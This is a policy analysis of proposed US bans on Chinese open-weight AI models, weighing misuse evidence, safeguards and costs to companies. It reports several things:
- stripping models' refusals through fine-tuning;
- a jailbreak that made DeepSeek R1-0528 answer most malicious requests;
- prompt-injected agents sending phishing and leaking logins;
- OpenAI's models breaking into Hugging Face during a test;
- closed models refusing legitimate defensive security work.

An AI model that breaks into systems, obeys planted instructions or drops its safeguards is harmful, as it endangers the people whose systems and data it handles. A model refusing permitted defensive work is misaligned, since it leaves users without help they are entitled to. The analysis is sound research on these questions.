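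In all these cases the people at risk, or the people creating the risk, are likely to obey the law, so a ban could protect people even if every criminal ignored it. The Commerce Department followed this reasoning in June 2024 when it banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The department acted because Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and because the software had privileged access to its users' computers.

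Amodei's sentence rebuts the argument for a ban based on attacks, but not the one based on accidents, flaws and foreign influence, which still seems to me too weak to justify a general ban.

Unlike Kaspersky's software, a model on a private server has no connection back to its developer and has only the access that a company gives it. The company can review the code the model writes, restrict the tools it can use and load only file formats that cannot run code. If a ban forced the company to switch models, the replacement would have flaws too.

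A ban makes more sense where one flaw could hurt many people besides the user. Sharma notes that Congress's defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The Pentagon can be expected to obey, so premises 2 and 3 do not apply to that order. It is hard to decide how far such a ban should extend, because code that a startup writes may later end up with a defence contractor.

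### Whether attackers would obey

Premise 2 is close to true by definition. Breaking into a company's network is already a crime, and someone willing to risk prison for that is unlikely to delete K3 just because downloading it is also illegal.

Even in countries with working courts, the threat of punishment can do little to deter attackers. Uren describes Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers whom the US Justice Department links to more than 100 break-ins and over $100 million in ransom payments. In July 2026, a British court sentenced two leading members to five and a half years each, and Finland has extradited another alleged member to the United States. The group's known methods relied on tricking IT support desks rather than on AI.

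A ban on possessing a model might still help the police, who could act before an attack. But they would first have to know about the copy, and a file on a private hard drive is hard to detect. Most of the people they found would be hobbyists.

The weakness in premise 2 is that a ban may work even if the attacker disobeys it. If the attacker depends on a company to supply or run the model, only that company needs to obey.

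### Whether blocked attackers could still get the model

The journalist Tony Peng states premise 3 in its usual form. He says people share published weights around the world in minutes, and if America banned them, "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes Peng and disagrees. He replies that an attacker has to download the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of those. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them.

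*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, partly supports him. It states that removing a model from hosting sites is "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", but that motivated people can still get copies if somebody has saved the model or uploaded it elsewhere. MacCarthy and Peng may have different attackers in mind.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who writes about AI at work, argues that a ban on corporate use and hosting would work. He is surely right about companies. A bank's lawyers would not let it run an illegal model, and Amazon would not secretly sell access to one. A small firm might hide a copy on its own server, but it would risk prosecution to use a cheaper model. However, a ban could end nearly all corporate use without preventing any attacks. Attackers don't run legitimate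 American businesses, but some are customers of them, so only the ban on hosting would affect attackers.

Defenders of premise 3 have three replies to MacCarthy, and the one about mirrors (copies of a model posted by other people) is weaker than it first appears. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) measured how models with their refusals removed spread online. Other people repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed formats that need less memory. One prolific account, huihui-ai, had published 192 originals, which others had turned into roughly 1,800 compressed copies, so deleting an original achieves little.

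But the study found these copies mainly on Hugging Face and Ollama, both American companies, so a legal duty to remove every copy of a model would bind them. The study also found that application developers respond more to the compressed, ready-to-run versions than to the number of uploads, so removing those versions might deter many people. The practical problem would be recognising renamed copies. Developers can embed a fingerprint in a model to let others trace its descendants, though Tse and colleagues say that such signals are harder to sustain when anyone can alter the weights.

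Foreign hosts are a more serious problem. ModelScope, the Chinese download site, allows any user to upload a model, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*. One user recommends it as the Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face in *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum about preparing for restrictions on Hugging Face. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach offshore companies. He proposes cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against scam centres and child abuse networks.

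Beijing has its own reasons to limit the most capable models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. People have been predicting a Chinese crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observes that open releases have continued. Even if China adopts the reviews, they will apply to future models. MacCarthy's remedy would have no effect on K3 unless ModelScope also took it down.

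Most people who have already downloaded K3 would have to rent a machine powerful enough to run it, but a cloud company usually doesn't know what a customer has loaded onto a rented server. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests addressing covert large-scale use with attestation, in which the chip certifies what it is running, and with liability for platforms that host models without attestation. Cloud companies would need to check many lawful customers this way to find a few attackers, and the checks would miss anyone running a small model on a laptop.

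A blocked attacker can also switch to another model. The attacker could fine-tune away a closed model's safety training, as researchers did with GPT-3.5 Turbo in a 2024 experiment that *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites, but the developer might notice. A ban on only Chinese models would also leave American and European open-weight models available, which the attacker could use without that risk.

### Guns, copyright and contraband

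MacCarthy likens premise 3 to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments have banned guns anyway, he writes, and made the public much safer. They also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, knowing that some people will break the law. He is right that imperfect enforcement is a poor reason to have no law. But critics of a ban claim only that this particular law would leave attackers almost as well supplied as before.

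Guns are a poor comparison on that point because they are physical objects. Each gun the police seize leaves one fewer, and a ban on sales gradually makes the rest scarcer and more expensive. Deleting a copy of K3 doesn't make it scarcer, because anyone who still has a copy can make more for almost nothing. The comparison does fit K3 better than it fits a small model, because the hardware needed to run K3 is scarce.

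Copyright is a closer comparison, since films and music are files, like model weights. Closing a large pirate site makes piracy less convenient, so some people start paying, but a determined person can still find almost any film. Studios can tolerate that because each illegal copy costs them little. A government that fears a biological attack cannot be as tolerant of people who evade a ban, because a single group might be enough to carry out an attack.

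Laws against child sexual abuse material have two advantages that a ban on K3 would lack. The material has no lawful use, so the laws do not burden honest businesses, and most governments will help to remove it. The comparison is closer for a model that someone has stripped of its refusals and advertised for attacks, but even a model without refusals can have lawful uses. Hugging Face needed one when it investigated the July break-in, because the American models it tried first could not distinguish its requests from an attacker's.

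MacCarthy writes that outlawed models would become as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as the dark web's trade in stolen credit cards and cyberattack tools. This comparison also helps his opponents, because the people who buy those things are the ones a ban is supposed to stop, and they already know where to find them.

MacCarthy calls banning open models "a terrible idea" and would outlaw only those that fail a safety assessment, so he is not defending the bans that officials discussed in July. A government could justify such a narrow ban with much less evidence that it stopped attackers, because few lawful users would lose anything.

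### What lawful users would lose

Premise 4 needs the least defence. Companies that answer to auditors, insurers and customers will generally obey a ban, and they would lose some benefit by doing so, since they would not have been running the models otherwise. How much they would lose depends on the price and quality of the alternatives.

A ban on use would take some security tools away from lawful companies. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in and, by its own account quoted in Uren, finished in hours what would usually take days. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that attackers "obviously don’t respect any guardrails" and that defenders need the same capabilities. If he is right, a ban on use could increase the harm from attacks because defenders would lose tools that attackers kept using.

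The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that anyone can examine published weights, including American security researchers and government testers, and that people in other countries would continue to do so after a ban forced Americans to stop. Congress could prevent most of this loss of American research by exempting research and security work, but an exemption would be less help to a company that discovers an intrusion at night and has never applied for one.

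### A thousand would-be misusers

A hypothetical example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a certain open-weight model to cause harm, and the United States orders every host it can reach to drop the model. The order stops only people who depend on one of those hosts and who give up when they lose it, rather than moving to a foreign host, a saved copy or another model of similar ability. The number stopped is 1,000 multiplied by the share who depend on those hosts and by the share of those who give up.

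| Depend on hosts that US law can reach | Of those, give up when blocked | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 400 | 600 |
| 80% | 10% | 80 | 920 |
| 20% | 50% | 100 | 900 |
| 20% | 10% | 20 | 980 |

The two shares are multiplied, so the fraction of people the order stops cannot exceed the smaller share. If only 20 percent of people depend on American hosts, the order can stop at most 200, even if all of them give up when blocked. If only 10 percent of blocked people give up, it can stop at most 100, even if everyone depends on American hosts. MacCarthy's argument therefore holds only if both shares are fairly high, so his critics are right if either one is low.

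For a model as large as K3, dependence on a host is probably high, because few people own the hardware to run it. The share who give up is much less certain, because it depends on how good the foreign hosts and the alternative models are, and nobody in this debate has measured it. For a model that runs on a laptop, dependence is low once people have downloaded it, so the share who give up hardly matters.

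Counting people also leaves out how much harm each of them could do. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 are casual misusers, of whom 80 percent depend on American hosts, and half of those give up. The other 50 are skilled. Only 20 percent of them depend on American hosts, and 10 percent of those give up. The order then stops 380 casual misusers and one skilled one, or 38 percent of the total. It prevents 38 percent of the harm if everyone would do the same amount, but only 8 percent if each skilled misuser would do 100 times as much as a casual one.

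With these numbers, the result depends on whether the people who give up easily are the ones who would have done serious damage. They might be for common fraud or harassment, where many people of modest ability do the damage, but probably not for an attack on a power grid. The case for blocking hosts would be much stronger if a model could make a novice as dangerous as an expert, because the 380 casual misusers would then matter as much as anyone. In an example from MacCarthy that hints at this possibility, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The exchange shows that the model would provide instructions, but not that a novice could have followed them.

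If the order instead forbade American companies to run the model for their own work but let the hosts keep serving other customers, it would stop none of the 1,000, except any who were misusing an employer's copy. In a ban that covers both corporate use and hosting, nearly all the effect on attackers therefore comes from the hosting part, while the part on corporate use burdens companies. Even the hosting part need not be a ban, since checks on customers and filters on requests would block some of the same misusers while lawful customers kept the model.

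The example assumes that a ban would not change what developers publish, but it might. MacCarthy argues that the United States would have more leverage over China if it made safety testing a condition of selling in its market. Moonshot has some money at stake, since its API revenue has reportedly tripled since K3's release, according to Sharma, and its licence lets it charge large hosts. But the United States only has this leverage if a developer can regain access by making a safer model. A ban on all Chinese models would give Moonshot no such reason to improve its safeguards.

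### Which bans the argument defeats

The argument succeeds against a general ban on American businesses running Chinese open-weight models if the reason for the ban is that criminals or hostile states might use the models. The ban would burden the businesses without removing the attackers' copies. The argument is stronger still if the ban does not cover equally capable models from other countries.

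The argument only partly succeeds against restrictions on hosts. Removing a dangerous model from American download sites and clouds would probably stop some casual misusers but few skilled ones, so the decision depends on how much harm casual misusers could do with the model and how many lawful customers would lose access to it. The argument has almost no force against a ban on Chinese models in military systems, because that ban is meant to protect the user.

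The argument also does not defeat a rule that applies before a developer publishes weights, because premise 3 assumes that the weights are already public. Meta plans to release the weights of its model Muse Spark 1.2. If a law required Meta to test the model first and withhold it if it failed, attackers would have no published copy of a failed model to download. NTIA accepted in 2024 that limits on publishing certain models, such as those trained on biological data, might make biological weapons harder to develop. An attacker might still steal the weights or find an equally good foreign model, and the delay would put Meta and its users at some disadvantage. But those objections need evidence about particular models and their substitutes, and the fact that K3 cannot be recalled is not evidence of that kind.

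## Evidence on misuse, safeguards and defence

Researchers have tried to measure the marginal risk of open weights in cyberattacks and biology, but have mostly tested what models can do rather than how criminals use them.

### Kimi K3's hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test AI models for their governments, published results on K3's hacking ability a week after Moonshot announced the model. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

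ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks, and gives partial credit. K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

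The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route its designers had deliberately included.

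K3's distance from the best models offers limited reassurance, because the institutes switched off the American models' outside safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an attacker who cannot get past the American safeguards, the alternative to K3 is GLM-5.2, so K3's marginal risk is its gain of eight points and six steps over that model. K3 adds much less for an attacker who can get past them.

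The assessment may also understate what skilled users could do with K3. Its weights were not yet public, and the institutes do not report training it further to improve it. Such results also become outdated quickly. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two AI models had solved UK AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no planted flaw. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Open-weight models have been following closed ones by months, so K3's scores are a poor guide to what people will be able to download in 2027.

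### Attacks since September 2026

On 24 November, the NCSC post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* provided some evidence that attackers use open models, which laboratory tests cannot show. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen the increase across several sectors since September.

The attackers use programs that direct a model through a break-in, trying one weakness after another. Developers originally designed these programs for security testers, who attack a client's systems with permission. The program getting the most attention, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these programs "combined with cheap, capable open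 models or illegal API resellers", which offer unauthorised access to closed models.

The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on open models and how many on resold access, so it is hard to estimate how much open weights contributed. If most attackers could switch to a reseller for a little more money, removing open models would mainly raise their costs, but open models may matter much more if closed developers can find and cut off resellers quickly.

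The agency also said that the attackers had exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker lacked. That counts against the idea that open models have created a new class of threat. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and a criminal who can attack a hundred companies for what one attack used to cost will do more damage, even without new techniques. The NCSC thought ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. For now the attacks are also easy to detect, because the programs make many noisy attempts.

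### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, a model might make a novice as dangerous as an expert. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with the physical work of biology.

The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

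The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight reduction and more than a doubling.

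This result does not settle the matter, partly because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models have also changed. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A later model that makes fewer mistakes might help more. People who know how to question a model might also get more help from it, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". But the trial also removed some obstacles an attacker would face,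 by supplying a working laboratory and letting participants do the tasks separately.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Novices tackled eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On four of the sets, experts had also been scored using the internet without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

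The two results are compatible because answering a hard question about cells is different from keeping cells alive. They suggest that AI gave novices a lot of help with knowledge and at most modest help with manual skill. They don't show whether late-2026 models have narrowed that gap.

Neither study compared open models with closed ones. Hong and colleagues used closed models with the safety filters turned off, which is a rough substitute for an open model whose safeguards have been removed. To measure what open weights add, a trial would need to compare novices using such an open model with novices using whatever else they could get, including closed models with their filters on.

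### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure that difference without human subjects. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe simulating an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology and hacking, and compared it with other models.

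One biology test shows why the developers did not test only the version they planned to release. Human experts score about 20 percent on its long questions about making biological weapons. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained version beat the experts.

In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. It generally outscored the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but on most tests some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking, which remained worse than o3's, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network exercises without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's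 safety advisers judged even the retrained versions to be below its "High" threshold, and OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights. In biology, a model crosses that threshold when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

The comparison has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But in biology they compared it with a version of o3 that does not refuse, to estimate what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. If few attackers could do that, gpt-oss gave the others more additional help than the comparison suggests. A richer or more inventive team might also have got more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI was judging its own product, although an outside group, SecureBio, helped with some of the biology tests and found that the retrained model performed about as well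 as o3.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that the small risks added by successive open releases can build up, and the hacking results since then fit that pattern. In August 2025 gpt-oss could not finish a simulated attack unaided, and by July 2026 people could download a model that sometimes finished a 32-step attack. The tests were different, but open models have clearly become better at hacking, and K3 was only a moderate improvement on GLM-5.2. There was less room for such progress in biology. On OpenAI's test of practical know-how, the best models of 2025, open and closed, were already within five percentage points of human experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

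A government would therefore need to decide how much total risk is too much and estimate how much each release adds. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

### How well safeguards survive publication

OpenAI's team got gpt-oss to refuse almost nothing while keeping its general ability. Others with far smaller budgets have done the same to many open models, and MacCarthy writes that it sometimes takes minutes. Tse and colleagues report that even fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own business may unknowingly make it less safe.

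For this reason, testing how firmly a model refuses is a poor way to measure the risk of publishing it. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including the open-weight gpt-oss. In one test, it used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round refusals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, then answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. That gap matters when a model runs on a host's servers, where customers cannot change the weights, but much less for a downloaded copy, because the person who has it can remove the refusals from either model.

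CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. It added that anyone running the model themselves could get round its safeguards, however strong.

CAISI also measured prompt injection, which harms the people running a model. AI agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. This is a good reason for a bank not to build an agent on R1-0528, but a weaker reason to avoid all Chinese models, because GLM-5.2 also appeared to resist hijacking better than the others CAISI had tested.

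### Protection inside the weights

Outside filters no longer apply once a model is on someone else's machine, so researchers have tried to make the weights themselves harder to misuse. One approach, training a finished model to forget a dangerous subject, has had poor results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work showing that the best such methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights.

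Another approach is to remove dangerous text before training so that the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and found the missing ability hard to restore. According to Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), an attacker with enough text and computing power should still be able to restore part of it.

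OpenAI's experience suggests that developers have to filter thoroughly. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The remaining data was presumably enough to learn from. Wallace and colleagues also found that much of their retrained model's improvement in biology came from using a web browser, so a model that never learned a subject may be able to look some of it up.

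Filtering also removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine developers. Roland and colleagues, most of them at the research company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, designed a method that lets a developer keep the knowledge in some copies of a model and leave it out of others. They add a small module for each sensitive subject throughout the network. When the training text is about virology, the virology module is switched on and always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. On ordinary text, the shared part does the learning, and the method sometimes switches on a random module so that the shared part learns to work with or without it. Most of the model's knowledge of virology ends up in the virology module. The developer can delete that module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved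 customers.

The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. Training five filtered models would have taken five times as much compute as training the one modular model that replaced them. The method did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. In that test, the modular model predicted text on its deleted subjects only as well as an ordinary model does 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for filtering.

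The 60 percent figure overstates how much knowledge of the subject remains, because part of it is general skill with language, which helps a model predict text on any subject. The separation also improved as the models got larger, up to 5 billion weights. K3 has 560 times as many, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether the trend continues that far, or whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text to restore a deleted subject, and a well-funded group would have far more. Amodei has called the work promising, which seems fair, but it doesn't yet give a developer good grounds for declaring a frontier model safe to publish.

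### The Hugging Face intrusion

Deleting a model's cybersecurity module would also make it unavailable to defenders. Hugging Face needed this kind of capability in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. The models got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on the machine processing it, then collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI tools helped staff notice the break-in, and they then wanted a model to read through the record of the attack.

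Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried closed models, which blocked its requests because the record was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The team then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

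Closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, carried out the attack, and an open model helped with the defence. But OpenAI was running the closed models itself in a test, so the incident is little evidence of which models criminals choose.

Hugging Face's experience is better evidence about what defenders need. The company needed a model that would not refuse, and it benefited from one that kept its data private. A closed developer could provide a willing model by checking security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. Privacy is harder for it to offer, because the customer's data would normally still go to somebody else's servers. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

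A ban on Chinese models would have made the July investigation harder. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work as of June, so Hugging Face would have had to use a weaker one. A weaker model might have been good enough, since reading a record of an attack is probably easier than carrying one out.

Sacks told a similar story about K3, which he said had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. His post, reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), is an anecdote from someone arguing against limits on American models. Still, the government tests make both stories plausible. K3 and GLM-5.2 help with attack techniques when asked, and a defender who has to reproduce an attack to stop it is asking for the same help.

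### Attackers and defenders

The industry letter that Microsoft published and Amodei's reply on Anthropic's website differ on whether broad access to models helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei wants to settle the question by testing models before release rather than by assumption.

There is evidence that AI in general helps defenders of software. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which NCSC head Richard Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Horne did not say how many of those people used open models.

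The NCSC nevertheless expects attackers to gain more at first. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, has warned that automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says in its summary that defenders "can’t use AI in the same way attackers can". An attacker loses little when a model makes a mistake, but a defender's model can stop a hospital working if it shuts down the wrong machine. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

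If good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen, many victims need time or staff to install fixes more than they need a good model. Open models can help a capable security team like Hugging Face's, but they help a small company less if it has not updated its server in two years, and that is the kind of target K3 could attack in the government test.

The letter also claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Independent researchers do need weights for much of this work. Government testers may not, since UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights were public and tested closed American models with their safeguards off. Attackers can study open weights too, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may use an open model to look for vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

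Amodei's main example is biology, where he thinks attack could be much faster than defence. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, to show how long defence takes. The trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence against fast attacks by novices using mid-2025 models, but he is worried about stronger models, and perhaps about more skilled people. Defence is slow whatever tests of AI models show, because people still have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of others, however quickly a model designs it. A software company, by contrast, can send a fix to every customer in a day.

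The letter's examples of defence all come from cybersecurity, so its signatories and Amodei could both be right about the fields they know best. A developer might then reasonably publish a model that is strong at security work but withhold one equally strong at virology. If modules like those of Roland and colleagues work at full scale, the developer could publish a single model that keeps the security knowledge but not the virology.

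## Costs to American companies and the charge of protectionism

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would cost an American company that uses one the expense of switching, plus any increase in its bill from using the best model still allowed. The total cost to American companies would depend on how many use these models and how much more the replacements cost. Several organisations publish adoption figures, but they count different things.

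### What the adoption figures count

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, wrote on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. The firm is often quoted as saying that 80 percent of American startups use Chinese models, but its figure leaves out developers who use only closed models. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, has clarified the figure in the same way, according to CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. If a quarter of startups built on open models, the figure would mean that one startup in five used a Chinese model. Ramaswamy and Perault describe no survey behind the number, so it is best read as an investor's estimate.

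In the Y Combinator survey, nearly half of founders said open-weight models powered their products. The survey includes founders who use no open models, but it counts open models from every country, and startups in an accelerator's network are probably keener on AI than most businesses.

Better data come from gateways, services that pass a customer's requests to many different models and count the tokens. On the gateway run by Databricks, a data software company, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3 percent in July 2026 to 30.9 percent in November (Blake, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, 2026). The data cover more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). At Vercel, which hosts web applications, the share rose from 29 percent in June (Vercel, *AI Gateway Production Index*, 2026) to 56 percent in August (Vaughan-Nichols,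 *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). At OpenRouter, it rose from 31 percent to 78 percent in the year to late November (OpenRouter, *State of AI 2026*, 2026).

These shares again include open models from every country. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) separates models by origin and reports that Chinese models processed at least 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November. But OpenRouter has customers worldwide, and an earlier study of its traffic, cited in Liao's *China AI System #4*, traced 47 percent of tokens to American billing addresses and 6 percent to Chinese ones. Multiplying the Chinese models' share by the American customers' share would not give American use of Chinese models, because Americans may choose different models from other customers.

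Token counts also exaggerate how much companies depend on open models, because they use cheap models for bulk work. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, one DeepSeek model processed 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, about six times as many as the next model. Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter.

Spending records suggest much lower adoption. Ramp, which provides corporate cards, found that in July 6.1 percent of its customers who buy AI paid a platform that serves open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 43.5 percent of businesses in the same data paid Anthropic. The 6.1 percent figure probably misses companies that run models on their own machines or rent them from a general cloud provider.

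Chinese models are most dominant among people who modify models. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1 percent of new fine-tuned versions of open models in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, according to data from an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia, cited in Huxiu's *从1%到69%，美国AI对中国开源模型的依赖有多深？* (2026). Many of those versions are experiments, but some are commercial products. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to a model derived from Qwen, and that the legal technology company Harvey trained its newest model on top of K3. DoorDash, by contrast, plans to keep sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026).

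Most American businesses could therefore keep their main AI supplier under a ban. The ban would do more harm to AI startups and to larger companies that have moved routine work to cheap models.

### One company's bill

By Nolan's figures, Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens in August 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost about half that. K3 costs $3 for input and $15 for output. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model two points below Fable 5 on a general index of ability, at 30 percent of the price, and three points below the leading closed model, at 60 percent of the price.

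The price gap between open and closed models is wider for ordinary models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026) compared list prices for 358 models on OpenRouter in early November and found that closed models were a median of 5.6 times as expensive (95 percent interval 3.75 to 9.05). On Vercel, open models processed 56 percent of tokens in August but accounted for 14 percent of estimated spending, so the average token on a closed model cost about eight times as much. Neither comparison adjusts for quality, and companies presumably give closed models the harder jobs.

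Suppose a startup with 20 employees uses 10 billion input tokens and 1 billion output tokens a month. It sends the routine 90 percent of its work to Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash, which costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and the hard 10 percent to K3. A ban on Chinese models then forces the startup to switch.

| Models used | Routine work | Hard work | Monthly bill |
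|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban: GLM-5.3-Flash and K3 | $1,800 | $4,500 | $6,300 |
| American open model at the same price as GLM-5.3-Flash; leading closed model | $1,800 | $7,500 | $9,300 |
| Closed model at 5.6 times the price of GLM-5.3-Flash; leading closed model | $10,080 | $7,500 | $17,580 |
| Closed model at 5.6 times the price of GLM-5.3-Flash; Fable 5 | $10,080 | $15,000 | $25,080 |

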